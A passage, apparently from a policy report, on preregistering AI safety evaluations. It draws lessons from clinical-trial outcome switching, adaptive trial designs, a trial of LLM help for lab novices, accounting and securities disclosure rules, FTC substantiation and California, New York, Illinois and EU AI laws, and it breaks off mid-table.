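Registration helps readers only if somebody compares the entry with the paper. Goldacre and colleagues did this for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015. For each trial, they looked for a protocol dated before the trial began and used the registry entry if they found none. Two researchers checked each trial, and a senior colleague then repeated the check. They counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the paper disclosed the change.

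The papers correctly reported 74 of the 97 planned primary outcomes (76%). They reported only 55% of the planned secondary outcomes, and they added 365 outcomes without saying that these were new, an average of 5.4 per trial. The researchers wrote to the journal about each of the 58 trials with a discrepancy.

| Journal | Trials | Primary outcomes correctly reported | Letters sent | Letters published |
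|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 4 of 9 | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 1 of 4 | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 18 of 22 | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 24 of 34 | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 27 of 28 | 20 | 0 |
| All | 67 | 74 of 97 | 58 | 23 |

The 58 letters do not mean that 58 trials had misleading main results. The *New England Journal of Medicine* correctly reported all but one primary outcome and still received 20 letters, so most of these must have concerned secondary or added outcomes. Goldacre and colleagues chose not to judge whether a change affected a trial's conclusions. They cite a more worrying earlier review of eight studies that had checked the effect of switching outcomes, which found that switching favoured significant results in half the trials.

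The journals' responses varied. The *BMJ* published its letters as online comments and formally corrected one trial. *The Lancet* printed most of its letters, after an average of 150 days, but usually left the trial's authors to reply and gave no view itself. *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* rejected every letter. Both said they lacked space to report every planned outcome, although papers in both reported unplanned ones. The *New England Journal of Medicine* also denied that it had ever required authors to comply with CONSORT, despite being on its list of endorsing journals.

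The editors of *Annals of Internal Medicine* argued, correctly, that researchers sometimes choose poor outcomes at the start and should be able to improve them. CONSORT already allows this if the paper reports the change. Readers can compare the documents themselves, as the *New England Journal of Medicine* argued, but each comparison took the project's trained researchers between one and seven hours. Only 29 of the 67 trials had a public protocol from before the trial started, and one trial had three different lists of outcomes from the same period, in two registers and a protocol.

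Some discrepancies were easy to miss. In one hepatitis trial, the plan called for a measure four weeks after treatment ended. The paper instead reported the result for the fourth week of treatment, and the editors mistook this "week 4" result for the planned one. CONSORT treats each time point as a separate outcome because researchers could otherwise pick the most favourable one. The number of attempts in an AI test needs to be specified just as precisely.

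Goldacre and colleagues also followed the project's own rule, disclosing in their paper that they had added two outcomes that were not in their original protocol.

### Comparing plans and papers with software

Reviewers seldom check this. In a survey of reviewers for medical journals, only 34.3% had looked at a trial's register entry in the previous two years. *RegCheck* (Cummins, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure and presents a free tool that should make the comparison faster.

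The user gives RegCheck the registration and the paper and chooses what to compare, such as the sample size or the primary outcome. RegCheck splits both documents into short passages and finds the ones closest in meaning to each item. A language model then uses these passages to classify the item as a deviation, no deviation or insufficient evidence. By default it assesses each item separately, so that a mistake about the hypotheses does not affect the assessment of the statistics. The report links each result to exact quotations, which the user can check in the original documents.

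In a made-up example, a diabetes trial registers the average change in patients' blood sugar as its primary outcome, but the paper reports the proportion of patients whose blood sugar fell below a certain level. RegCheck flags the switch. It also flags that the kidney function cutoff for excluding patients changed from 30 to 45, which a tired reviewer could easily miss.

Cummins and colleagues have not yet published a measured accuracy for RegCheck. They say it seems generally very accurate in their own use and has caught deviations that team members had missed, but they advise users to verify every result because it produces both false positives and false negatives. Their formal evaluation, now under way, will test whether RegCheck's results match human reviewers' judgments at least as often as the reviewers agree with one another, and whether it finds inconsistencies planted in artificial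 papers. The planted inconsistencies should give clearer results, since experts often disagree about what counts as a deviation.

A similar tool could compare a frozen evaluation protocol with a system card. RegCheck can run entirely on the user's own computer, which would suit an auditor whose protocol has to stay secret. However, no tool can find departures from a plan that is too vague to establish what would count as one, and Cummins and colleagues note that many registrations are this vague.

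### Changes planned in advance

Researchers may change a trial while it is running, for example by stopping early if a drug is clearly working, dropping the weaker of two doses or recruiting more patients. FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) defines an adaptive design as one that allows "prospectively planned modifications" based on data from the trial's own participants. The protocol must specify the possible changes before the trial starts. An unplanned change in response to surprising results does not make a trial adaptive in this sense.

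The E20 guideline is an ICH draft that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued for comment in September 2025. FDA still listed it as a draft, "not for implementation", in May 2026. It does not replace existing guidance, so FDA's own document on adaptive designs remains relevant. MedPath's *ICH Releases Draft E20 Guideline on Adaptive Clinical Trial Designs* dates that document to November 2019.

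Under the draft, the researchers state in advance how many times and when they will look at the data, what they may change, and what rule they will use to decide. They also choose statistical methods that account for these looks. If they increase the number of patients based on the effect seen so far, but analyse the trial as though nothing had changed, the risk of a false positive can more than double.

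A simple example shows why repeated looks are a problem. Suppose a drug has no effect and the researchers plan to enrol 1,000 patients. They test the results after every 200 patients and announce success the first time a result is significant at the usual 5% level. If each test used different patients, the risk of at least one false positive would be

1 − 0.95^5 ≈ 23%.

Each test reuses the earlier patients' data, so the results tend to agree and the risk is lower, about 14%. This is still almost three times the 5% the researchers would report.

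An error budget prevents this by dividing the 5% among the looks. The table shows two ways to divide it.

| Patients so far | Cumulative risk if every test uses 5% | Threshold, equal budget | Threshold, budget saved for the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5.0% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 400 | 8.3% | 1% | 0.4% |
| 600 | 10.7% | 1% | 0.5% |
| 800 | 12.6% | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 14.2% | 1% | 3% |

The thresholds in each of the last two columns add up to 5%, so the total risk cannot exceed 5%, however closely the tests agree. (More refined methods account for the overlap between tests and allow about 1.6% at each of the five looks.) Suppose the result after 400 patients has a p-value of 0.03. Without a budget, the researchers would stop and announce a success, but under either budget they have to continue. If the p-value is still 0.03 at the end, the trial succeeds under the second budget but fails under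 the first, so the researchers have to choose a budget before the trial.

A developer who checks a safety score after every 200 prompts and stops as soon as the model passes risks a false pass in the same way.

Early stopping also exaggerates the estimated effect, because a trial is most likely to stop when the results happen to look extreme. The draft therefore calls for methods that also correct the estimate. It suggests having an independent committee review the interim results, since researchers who know them may run the rest of the trial differently.

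Under the draft, researchers may depart from some planned rules. For example, if they planned to keep the more effective of two doses but the higher one turns out to have an unexpected safety problem, they may choose the lower one. They should use a statistical method that remains valid whichever dose they choose. This approach is a better model for AI evaluators than PREP-Eval's requirement to document each change, because it limits the damage a change can do instead of leaving readers to work out the effect.

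The extra planning takes time and money. Drug companies and industry groups have objected that the draft ICH E20 guideline would make them justify adaptive designs more thoroughly than ordinary ones (Eglovitch, 2026, *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*). Some extra justification seems reasonable, since the draft also warns that complicated adaptations can make a trial hard to interpret.

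Regulators keep some discretion after the results arrive. According to a law firm's summary, Mondaq's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance On Demonstrating Substantial Evidence Of Effectiveness*, FDA's June 2026 draft describes flexibility about the usual statistical threshold and lists a prespecified analysis among the factors that make evidence strong.

### A trial of AI help for laboratory novices

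Researchers have already used these methods in AI safety. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help beginners with laboratory work similar to the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group of 77 could use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers turned off. The other 76 could use only the internet. Both groups worked with harmless materials for up to 39 four-hour sessions between 26 June and 22 August 2025.

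The primary outcome was completing three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The researchers finalized parts of the plan at different times.

| When | What the researchers fixed or changed |
|---|---|
| Before participants began | The primary outcome, a one-sided test of whether AI helps, and the times at which a public randomness beacon would supply the numbers for assigning people to groups |
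| Day 2 | An easier standard in a preliminary pipetting task, which let more people move on |
| Before anyone submitted a DNA sample | A lower DNA yield for partial success in the assembly task |
| During or after the trial, before unblinding | The full analysis plan, with a different statistical test because few people were succeeding |
| After the last session, before unblinding | A pass mark for virus production one-fifth as high as the original |
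| After the planned analysis | The statistical models that pooled results across tasks |

The first and fourth rows correspond to separate entries on AsPredicted, the registration site that Thomas and colleagues also used. The researchers therefore registered the main question and primary outcome before the trial, but not every detail of the analysis.

The lower pass mark matters most because virus production was part of the primary outcome. Hong and colleagues explain that participants had received too little DNA to reach the original mark, and that they set the new one at a level their own staff could achieve. They changed the mark after all the work was finished, which would look suspicious in an ordinary AI evaluation. But they did not yet know which participants had used AI, so they could not have chosen the mark to favour either group. Results under both marks would still be useful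 to readers.

In the planned analysis, 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the core tasks. The ratio of these success rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial found no significant benefit, but it could not rule out that AI more than doubles the success rate. The researchers had expected about 19% of people to succeed without AI and 40% with it. They calculate that, because so few succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

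The researchers then fitted several statistical models that combined all five tasks and accounted for differences between participants. The model they selected estimates that AI raises the success rate on a typical similar task by a factor of 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. This is a sensible way to get more information from a trial with few successes, but it is exploratory because the researchers chose it after the planned analysis had proved uninformative. It also estimates the effect on a typical task rather than on the whole sequence.

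An accurate summary would first report the planned result, which was that 5.2% of novices with AI and 6.6% without it completed the core tasks. It would say that this difference is not significant and that the trial was too small to exclude a large effect in either direction. It could then add that a later, unplanned analysis estimated about 1.4 times as much success per task with AI, with an interval that includes the possibility of no effect. It would be wrong to conclude either that AI gives novices no help or that it makes them 1.4 times as successful. Hong and colleagues mostly keep the two analyses separate and label the second as post-hoc in their abstract. Their conclusion that the models "did not substantially increase" completion of complex procedures is a little too strong for such a wide interval.

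The cell-growing result needs similar care. Among all participants, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it, which narrowly misses significance (p = 0.059). Among those who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference was significant, at 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). The paper's discussion says that AI "did improve" performance on this task, but the task was one of four that the researchers tested separately as secondary outcomes. If they had divided a 5% significance threshold equally among the four, each task would have had a threshold of 1.25%, and neither result would have met it. They decided against such a correction because each task measures a different skill. That is reasonable for a reader who cares only about growing cells, but a reader who wants to know whether AI helped with any of the tasks needs the correction.

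A developer should not treat the lack of a significant difference as proof of safety, because a smaller and worse trial would be even less likely to find one. A better decision rule would limit how large the plausible effect could be. For example, a developer could promise to claim "no large uplift" only if the top of the 95% interval was below 2 (a doubling). The top of the interval is 2.62 in both analyses here, so the developer could not make that claim.

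The trial also shows how long good evidence can take to produce. Participants gained access to GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35, so the result does not describe any single fixed model. Hong and colleagues published the result in February 2026, almost six months after the last session, and warn against using it to estimate the worst that the most advanced models could do.

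## Consistency rules in accounting, securities and advertising law

AI developers publish a system card with each major model, and readers compare it with the previous one, much as investors compare a listed company's accounts from year to year. A clinical trial, by contrast, usually leads to one main result. Accounting, securities and advertising law already deal with companies that change a measure, promote a flattering one or make a claim before they have the evidence. Lawmakers and standard-setters did not write these rules for AI evaluations, so the rules apply to a safety record mostly by analogy.

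### Changed methods, errors and estimates

The international rules on accounting changes are in *International Accounting Standard 8 Basis of Preparation of Financial Statements* (IAS 8). The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) issues the standard, and companies in many countries outside the United States use its standards. A related standard, IFRS 18, gave IAS 8 this new title and becomes mandatory on 1 January 2027, according to Grant Thornton's *Get ready for IFRS 18*. The rules on changes are the same under the old title.

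| What changes | Example | Treatment under IAS 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting policy | A company starts to value its investment property at market value instead of cost | Apply the new policy to earlier years as if the company had always used it |
| Error | A company finds an arithmetical mistake or a fraud in last year's accounts | Restate the earlier figures |
| Estimate | A company learns that its machines will last eight years instead of ten | Apply the new estimate only from now on |

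A company may change an accounting policy only if a standard requires it or if the new policy gives reliable and more relevant information. If the change is voluntary, the company must explain why the new policy is better and how much it changes each affected figure. An error is a mistake in using information that the company had, or could reasonably have obtained, when it approved the accounts. The company must correct it without hindsight. In the standard's example, a company that recalculates an old liability for sick leave ignores an unusually severe flu season that came later. Even a small error breaches the standard if the company makes it deliberately to achieve a particular presentation.

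In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standards for auditors of listed companies. Its *AS 2820* (2008) requires the auditor's report to mention any material change of accounting principle and any correction of a material misstatement. The company must justify the new principle as preferable to the old one. If it cannot, and the effect is material, the auditor must issue a qualified or adverse opinion, which warns investors that the accounts are partly or wholly unreliable.

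### Two scorers and two models

Suppose a developer grades its old model's answers with a program, scorer A, and finds that 12% are harmful. It then switches to scorer B and reports 9% for its new model, which makes the new model look safer. But the old model's rate under scorer B is 7%.

| | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 12% | 7% |
| New model | Not run | 9% |

The apparent improvement of three percentage points has two parts:

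9 − 12 = (7 − 12) + (9 − 7) = −5 + 2.

Changing the scorer lowered the rate by five percentage points, and changing the model raised it by two. If the accounting rule for policy changes applied, the developer would have to publish the 7% and explain the change of scorer.

Under an earlier version of IAS 8, a company could include the whole adjustment from a changed accounting policy in the current year's profit. The IASB has since removed this option, as described in its explanation of the standard, which New Zealand's XRB republishes. A developer that leaves the 12% in place, as in the original comparison, does much the same, because it credits the new model with the effect of changing the scorer.

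The corrected comparison still needs a margin of error. If the developer used 400 prompts per model and the results are independent, the 95% interval for the difference is

0.02 ± 1.96 × √((0.07 × 0.93 + 0.09 × 0.91) / 400) ≈ 0.02 ± 0.038,

or from about −2 to +6 percentage points. The developer could no longer claim an improvement, but nobody could be confident that the new model was worse either. That would take about 1,400 prompts per model.

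Running the new model under scorer A would also help. If it scored 11%, it would look slightly better under A and slightly worse under B, and the developer would have to explain which scorer is right about the answers they score differently.

Under IAS 8, the developer might not have to reveal the 7%. If the two scorers use different definitions of harm, the switch resembles a change of policy, and the developer has to rescore the old model. If scorer A had a bug, such as counting refusals as harmful answers, the 12% was an error and the developer has to correct it. However, the standard classifies a new technique for measuring the same quantity as a change of estimate, and it classifies doubtful cases the same way. A developer could therefore say that scorer B measures harmful answers more accurately, and apply it only to the new model. The developer would still have to disclose how much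 the switch affected the current result, which would require scoring the new model with A but not the old model with B.

The American standard is somewhat stricter. It counts a change in the method of applying a principle as a change of principle. If a changed estimate is inseparable from a changed principle, the auditor has to report it like any other change of principle.

A safety record should probably treat every change of scorer as a change of policy. The exception for estimates makes sense for figures such as the life of a machine, where the old figure was reasonable given what the company knew. But an old model's stored answers have not changed, and they can be graded again with little effort. A forecast of how many users will get past a filter after release would be closer to an accounting estimate. The developer could revise that forecast as evidence came in without rewriting the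 old one.

Some evaluators already do part of this. Anthropic reported its new RNA scores for both Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, and Epoch AI retested some earlier models after it corrected FrontierMath. Anthropic also attributed Mythos Preview's zero on the DNA-screening test to a faulty grading script. By the same analogy, a developer that explains an old result this way should also publish a corrected score.

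Accounts cover fixed periods, so it is clear which earlier figures a company has to restate. Developers release models whenever they choose, sometimes only weeks apart, and no rule determines how many old ones they should rescore. A reasonable minimum would be every model that the developer mentions in its new claim. IAS 8 excuses a company that cannot restate its figures after every reasonable effort, for example because it never collected the necessary data. A developer that has withdrawn an old model could easily use the same excuse unless its frozen protocol required it to keep that model's answers.

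The shortage of auditors is harder to fix. Few independent auditors examine AI evaluations, and none has a duty like the one the PCAOB imposes on financial auditors to tell readers when the developer has changed its scorer.

### Reconciling a preferred measure with the standard one

Companies often publish their own version of profit, leaving out costs they consider unrepresentative. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) *Regulation G* (2003) requires a company that does this to also publish the closest figure calculated under generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP) and set out the differences between the two. For historical results, the company must give these differences in numbers.

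Anthropic's prospectus shows how far such figures can differ. For the first half of 2026, KJZZ's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026) gives an adjusted operating income of $1.6 billion, while International Business Times' *When Is Anthropic's IPO?* gives an operating loss of $693 million, so the adjustments must come to about $2.3 billion. The net loss was $80.7 billion, of which about $72.4 billion came from an accounting charge on convertible notes and similar financing. The three figures include different costs, and a reconciliation lets investors decide which ones they would count.

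The SEC's *Non-GAAP Financial Measures* (2021), which its staff last updated in December 2022, gives examples of measures that may mislead. Several have close analogies in AI testing, although the SEC does not draw them.

| Practice that may mislead investors | Analogy in an AI evaluation |
|---|---|
| Adjusting for a cost this year but not for similar costs in earlier years | Grading the new model with scorer B and the old one with scorer A |
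| Excluding one-off losses but not one-off gains | Looking for flawed questions only among those that count against the model |
| Giving the company's own measure the name of a standard one | Reporting a score on a modified test under the original test's name |
| Putting only the preferred measure in a headline | Announcing only the higher of two scores |

The second row applies to the earlier example in which excluding 12 ambiguous questions brought a model's score below the danger threshold. The evaluator may have been right about all 12, but should have checked the questions the model got wrong just as carefully.

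The SEC's staff also believe that some measures are misleading even with detailed disclosure. PREP-Eval, by contrast, relies on evaluators to document and explain their changes. For changes that decide whether a model passes, the staff's position seems better, since few readers of a system card will work through a list of exclusions.

Under a similar rule, OpenAI would have to report GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness as prominently as its 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. It would also have to reconcile the two scores by dividing the 37.2-percentage-point gap among its causes, such as keeping the model's private reasoning and summarising old turns. An accountant can usually reconcile figures from existing records, but an evaluator would need further expensive runs with one feature switched on at a time.

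The analogy requires a standard figure, but AI evaluation has no equivalent of GAAP. ARC Prize treats its Standard harness as the like-for-like measure, but only for its own test. For most dangerous capabilities, no accepted body has chosen a standard test, so a developer could pick an easy test and reconcile its preferred score with the result.

Regulation G also would not literally cover a safety score, even in a listed company's announcement, because it applies to financial measures and excludes operating ones. The SEC's January 2020 guidance on key performance indicators, which Deloitte's *Non-GAAP Financial Measures and Key Metrics* lists among the relevant rules, is more applicable. Under it, companies that change how they calculate such a metric should consider disclosing the change, the reasons for it and its effect. If a developer used a harmful-answer rate to explain its performance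 to investors, this guidance could require it to disclose a change of scorer.

### Half-truths and outdated statements

Rule 10b-5, the SEC's main rule against securities fraud, prohibits false statements about important facts in connection with buying or selling securities. It also prohibits half-truths, which mislead because of what they leave out. Regulation G uses almost the same wording for financial measures that companies devise themselves, and a company that complies with Regulation G can still be liable under Rule 10b-5.

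Suppose a developer tells investors that its testers tried 50 times to get a model's help with a cyberattack and never succeeded. If a second team had succeeded six times in 500 attempts, the statement would be true but misleading. A developer that said nothing about its tests would probably not violate this part of the rule, because the US Supreme Court ruled in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) that silence alone is not a half-truth. The rule may therefore give a cautious developer a reason to publish less.

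Courts also distinguish between statements that were false when made and statements that became false later. Suppose a developer reports that its safeguards let through 3% of harmful requests, then finds that its grader had missed half of the harmful answers, so the true figure was 6% all along. In *Stransky v. Cummins Engine* (1995), a federal appeals court explained that a company must correct such a statement within a reasonable time, even if the company originally believed it.

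Suppose the 3% was accurate, but three months later somebody publishes a technique that raises the rate to 20%. The court in *Stransky* rejected any duty to update a statement that was accurate when made. Another appeals court, in *In re Burlington Coat Factory* (1997), left room for a narrow duty, mainly for fundamental changes in a company's position. So it is uncertain whether securities law would require the developer to say anything.

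A frozen claim could remove this uncertainty, so that readers would not have to know which court's view applied. Brundage and colleagues want each audit finding to lapse when a key assumption fails, and a developer could similarly promise to withdraw its claim if the rate ever exceeds 5%.

Dated records would also be useful evidence in a securities fraud case. An investor who sues under Rule 10b-5 has to show that the company knew its statement was misleading or was reckless about it. A timestamped protocol and a full run log could help show what the company knew when it made the claim. This protects honest developers, but it may also discourage those worried about lawsuits from keeping good records.

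These rules have become more relevant to AI developers in the past year. Anthropic filed confidentially for a public offering on 1 June 2026 and published its prospectus on 26 October. It priced its shares at $83, and they began trading on 19 November, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The offering raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). OpenAI announced on 8 June that it had also filed confidentially but had not decided when to list, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. By late October its chief executive, Sam Altman, had ruled out a listing in 2026, according to KJZZ. Regulation G now applies to Anthropic but not to OpenAI, whereas Rule 10b-5 also protects people who buy shares in private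 companies such as OpenAI.

In its prospectus, Anthropic says it initially restricted access to Mythos Preview because of the model's capabilities, according to Financial Express' *From AI safety startup to Wall Street* (2026). Engadget's *Anthropic files to go public* (2026) lists four categories of risk in the filing: misuse, loss of control, authoritarian abuse and economic disruption. A separate law on registration statements lets investors sue a company over a false statement of an important fact without proving that the company knew it was false. Nothing suggests that Anthropic's safety statements are false. But readers cannot check its reason for restricting Mythos Preview against an earlier rule, because Anthropic had no cyber threshold at the time.

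Securities law protects investors, which limits its value for public safety. For liability, a statement has to matter to a reasonable investor, and a private lawsuit under Rule 10b-5 also requires a financial loss. A developer could make a false statement about weapons risk that endangered the public but barely affected its share price.

### Evidence before the claim

Advertising law has the closest legal match to freezing a claim before release. In a 1984 policy statement, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reaffirmed that advertisers must have a reasonable basis for their claims before they publish them. MLMLegal's *FTC Regulation of Advertising* gives *Pfizer, Inc.* (1972) as the leading case. Pfizer had advertised that its sunburn treatment, Un-Burn, numbed the nerves in burnt skin. The FTC decided that making such a claim without a reasonable basis was unfair to consumers, who cannot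 easily test a medicine themselves, but it dismissed the complaint against Pfizer.

The FTC's *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims* requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a claim "at the time the claim is made". For claims about health benefits or safety features, the advertiser must both have competent and reliable scientific evidence and rely on it. An advertiser who runs the study only after making the claim has broken the rule, even if the claim turns out to be true. By analogy, a developer could not defend a launch-day safety claim with a test that it finished a week later, or with an earlier test that nobody consulted when writing the claim.

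In its answers to common questions, the FTC also tells advertisers that they need at least the level of evidence they say they have. If this applied to a system card, a developer that cited "extensive red teaming" would need to have made more than a handful of attempts.

A hash of the results, timestamped before the launch page went live, would be good evidence of compliance. However, the advertising rule is weaker than a freeze in that it requires advertisers to have evidence before they make a claim, but lets them set the pass mark after seeing that evidence.

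| Order of events | Prior substantiation | Frozen decision rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claim, test | Not met | Not met |
| Test, pass mark, claim | Can be met | Not met |
| Pass mark, test, claim | Can be met | Met |

The second row covers the evaluator in the PRML example who froze a 6% limit after seeing a rate of 5.5%. The evaluator had evidence before making the claim, and whether that evidence was good enough would depend on what experts thought of the test and the limit.

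This is also where the analogy is weakest. The law firm Venable's *Advertising Law Tool Kit* (2026) describes a reasonable basis as the level and type of evidence that experts in the field would consider adequate. Experts on medicines largely agree about the value of controlled trials, but AI researchers have no comparable agreement about how many attempts, which tools or what pass mark would show that a model is safe. A developer could therefore probably find an expert to defend a weak test.

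The FTC has applied the doctrine to some claims about AI products. In 2024 it accused IntelliVision, which sells facial recognition software, of claiming without adequate evidence that its product had no racial or gender bias. In 2025 it brought a case against Workado, which had advertised its AI-text detector as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, the company had trained its model mainly on academic writing, and independent testing found it 53% accurate on general-purpose text. The case is a useful precedent for safety claims because a test result can be accurate for one kind of material and still not support a general claim.

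Both cases concerned ordinary product claims, not dangerous capabilities. Telling customers on a launch page that a model is safe resembles the advertising in those cases, and the FTC lists safety among the subjects that can influence a consumer's decision to buy. Applying advertising law to a system card is harder because the card is partly a technical report, and a claim about biological weapons may have little to do with why people buy a chatbot. California's ban on misleading safety statements by large AI developers applies whether or not a document counts as advertising.

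## What AI laws require developers to record at release

California's SB 53, a law on large AI developers that took effect in January 2026, bans misleading safety statements. New York's RAISE Act, which closely resembles it, takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028. The European Union covers the same developers through its AI Act and a code of practice. All of these rules call for a safety report by the time a developer releases a model, but none clearly requires the developer to fix its test rules or pass mark before it sees the scores.

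### California's SB 53

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), places its main duties on developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes its approach to ten subjects, including how it defines and assesses danger thresholds, uses outside testers and reviews the evidence before a release. The developer must then follow its framework, so a voluntary promise becomes enforceable once the developer includes it there.

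The developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outside evaluators took part, and any other steps the developer took under the framework. A system card can serve as the report. The law does not require the developer to publish its prompts, the number of attempts, the pass mark or the date it chose the pass mark.

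A developer that uses a model only internally sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from that use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets. It does not need to publish a report on the model.

If the developer makes a material change to its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It does not have to give notice under this rule before the change takes effect. Suppose the framework sets a limit of 5% harmful answers. On 1 March the new model scores 5.5%, on 2 March the developer raises the limit to 6%, and on 3 March it releases the model with a report that it meets the limit. The developer then has until 1 April to publish the new framework. A court might not accept this sequence, because a report that did not mention the change could be misleading.

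SB 53 lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but they must keep the unredacted information for five years. This rule does not cover details left out of a summary, because leaving them out is not a redaction, and the published report needs to contain only summaries. SB 53 does not separately require developers to keep run logs, discarded prompts or earlier drafts of their claims.

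The ban on false statements covers materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how the developer manages it, and the developer's compliance with the framework. The ban exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances. A dated protocol could help an honest developer show that its statement was reasonable, as it could in a securities case. Only the Attorney General can sue for the civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of a covered developer's annual revenue.

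SB 53 also protects employees who work on the most serious safety risks if they report a violation to the Attorney General. These employees are among the people most likely to know if a developer changed a pass mark after a test, but the change is a violation only if the developer's framework prohibits it or the resulting statement is misleading.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies most of SB 53's wording on frameworks, release reports, redactions and false statements. It is slightly stricter, requiring developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million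 for later ones. The original limits were $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

New York's act lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services write further rules, which is the most useful difference for dated records. The office may consider additional reporting requirements, including requiring developers to send it their frameworks. It might also be able to require a dated deposit of the test plan, although a developer could argue that this goes beyond the act.

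Illinois also requires audits, which Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as unique among the three states. The House passed the bill 110 to 0 in May 2026, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) gives its effective date as 1 January 2027. Developers don't have to publish a framework until a year later. The law sets no separate starting date for release reports, so they presumably become compulsory in 2027, before the framework they are supposed to follow. This should make little practical difference to developers that already have a framework under California law.

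The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer, from 2028, to hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must receive all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents. The audit report must describe and explain any material deviations from the law's requirements and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

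Illinois also requires developers to make the summaries in their release reports machine-readable. This would make it easier to compare one release with the next, perhaps with a tool like RegCheck.

### The EU's Model Report

The AI Act is binding, but most of the detail for the most capable models is in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which the European Commission released in July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. The safety rules are in a separate chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Anka Reuel, who co-wrote PREP-Eval, was one of the vice-chairs of the groups that drafted the Code.

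A developer that signs the Code must prepare a Safety and Security Model Report before release. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the report covers how the developer identified, analysed and reduced the risks, how the model behaves, what external evaluators did and any material changes in the risks. The developer must update it as the risks evolve. According to the law firm BCLP, the developer must send the report to the Commission's AI Office before the model reaches the market. The regulator should therefore see more than a typical system card contains, though the public may see less.

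The table compares the main rules. The EU column combines the voluntary Code with the penalties in the Act. Those penalties also apply to a developer that responds to a Commission request with misleading information.

| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release report due | By release | By release | By release | Before release |
| Main reader | Public | Public | Public | AI Office |
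| Changes to the framework | Published with reasons within 30 days | Same | Same | Reported to the AI Office |
| How long records last | Redacted material, 5 years | Same | Same, and audit reports while a model is in use plus 5 years | Evaluation records, 10 years after release |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

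Only the European penalty increases with the developer's revenue. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, a 3% penalty would be $600 million, compared with $1 million for a violation in California.

### Fixing the rules before the results

The three state laws require developers to describe their danger thresholds, which is the closest they come to requiring a frozen decision rule. A developer that publishes a numerical threshold before testing a model has in effect preregistered its pass mark. But the laws only require developers to describe how they approach thresholds, and a phrase such as "significantly help" may be enough. In the PRML example, the evaluator set a limit of 6% after seeing a rate of 5.5%. Choosing the limit late would not in itself have broken any of these laws, unless the framework already contained a lower one.

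The EU Code is somewhat more demanding. Signatories have to define measurable levels of risk in their frameworks, including at least one that the model has not reached, so a purely verbal threshold is not enough. A developer could still revise a level after seeing a score, as long as it updated its framework. Defining a measurable level also does not fix the prompts, exclusions or number of attempts used in testing.

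Lawmakers had reasons to leave these choices to developers. Tests become outdated quickly, and a law that named a benchmark in 2025 might now require a flawed one. FrontierMath, for example, had errors in 42% of its questions. An analysis for the California State Assembly described SB 53 as taking a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. But a law could require developers to deposit their own plans without prescribing the contents. This would cost little and would not tie developers to an outdated test.

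A developer can already bind itself to timestamp each protocol and pass mark before the final test by promising to do so in its framework. Breaking that promise would be a violation in all three states, and from 2028 an Illinois auditor would have to check whether the developer had kept it. Because these laws penalise broken promises but not vague ones, a cautious lawyer would probably advise the developer to make the promise outside the framework or not at all.

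### What an auditor could reconstruct

Suppose an auditor arrives a year after release and finds only the documents that the state laws require.

| What the auditor wants to know | Answer from the required documents |
|---|---|
| The wording of the framework on a given date | Usually, but a change may stay unpublished for up to 30 days |
| The risks assessed and the results | In summary |
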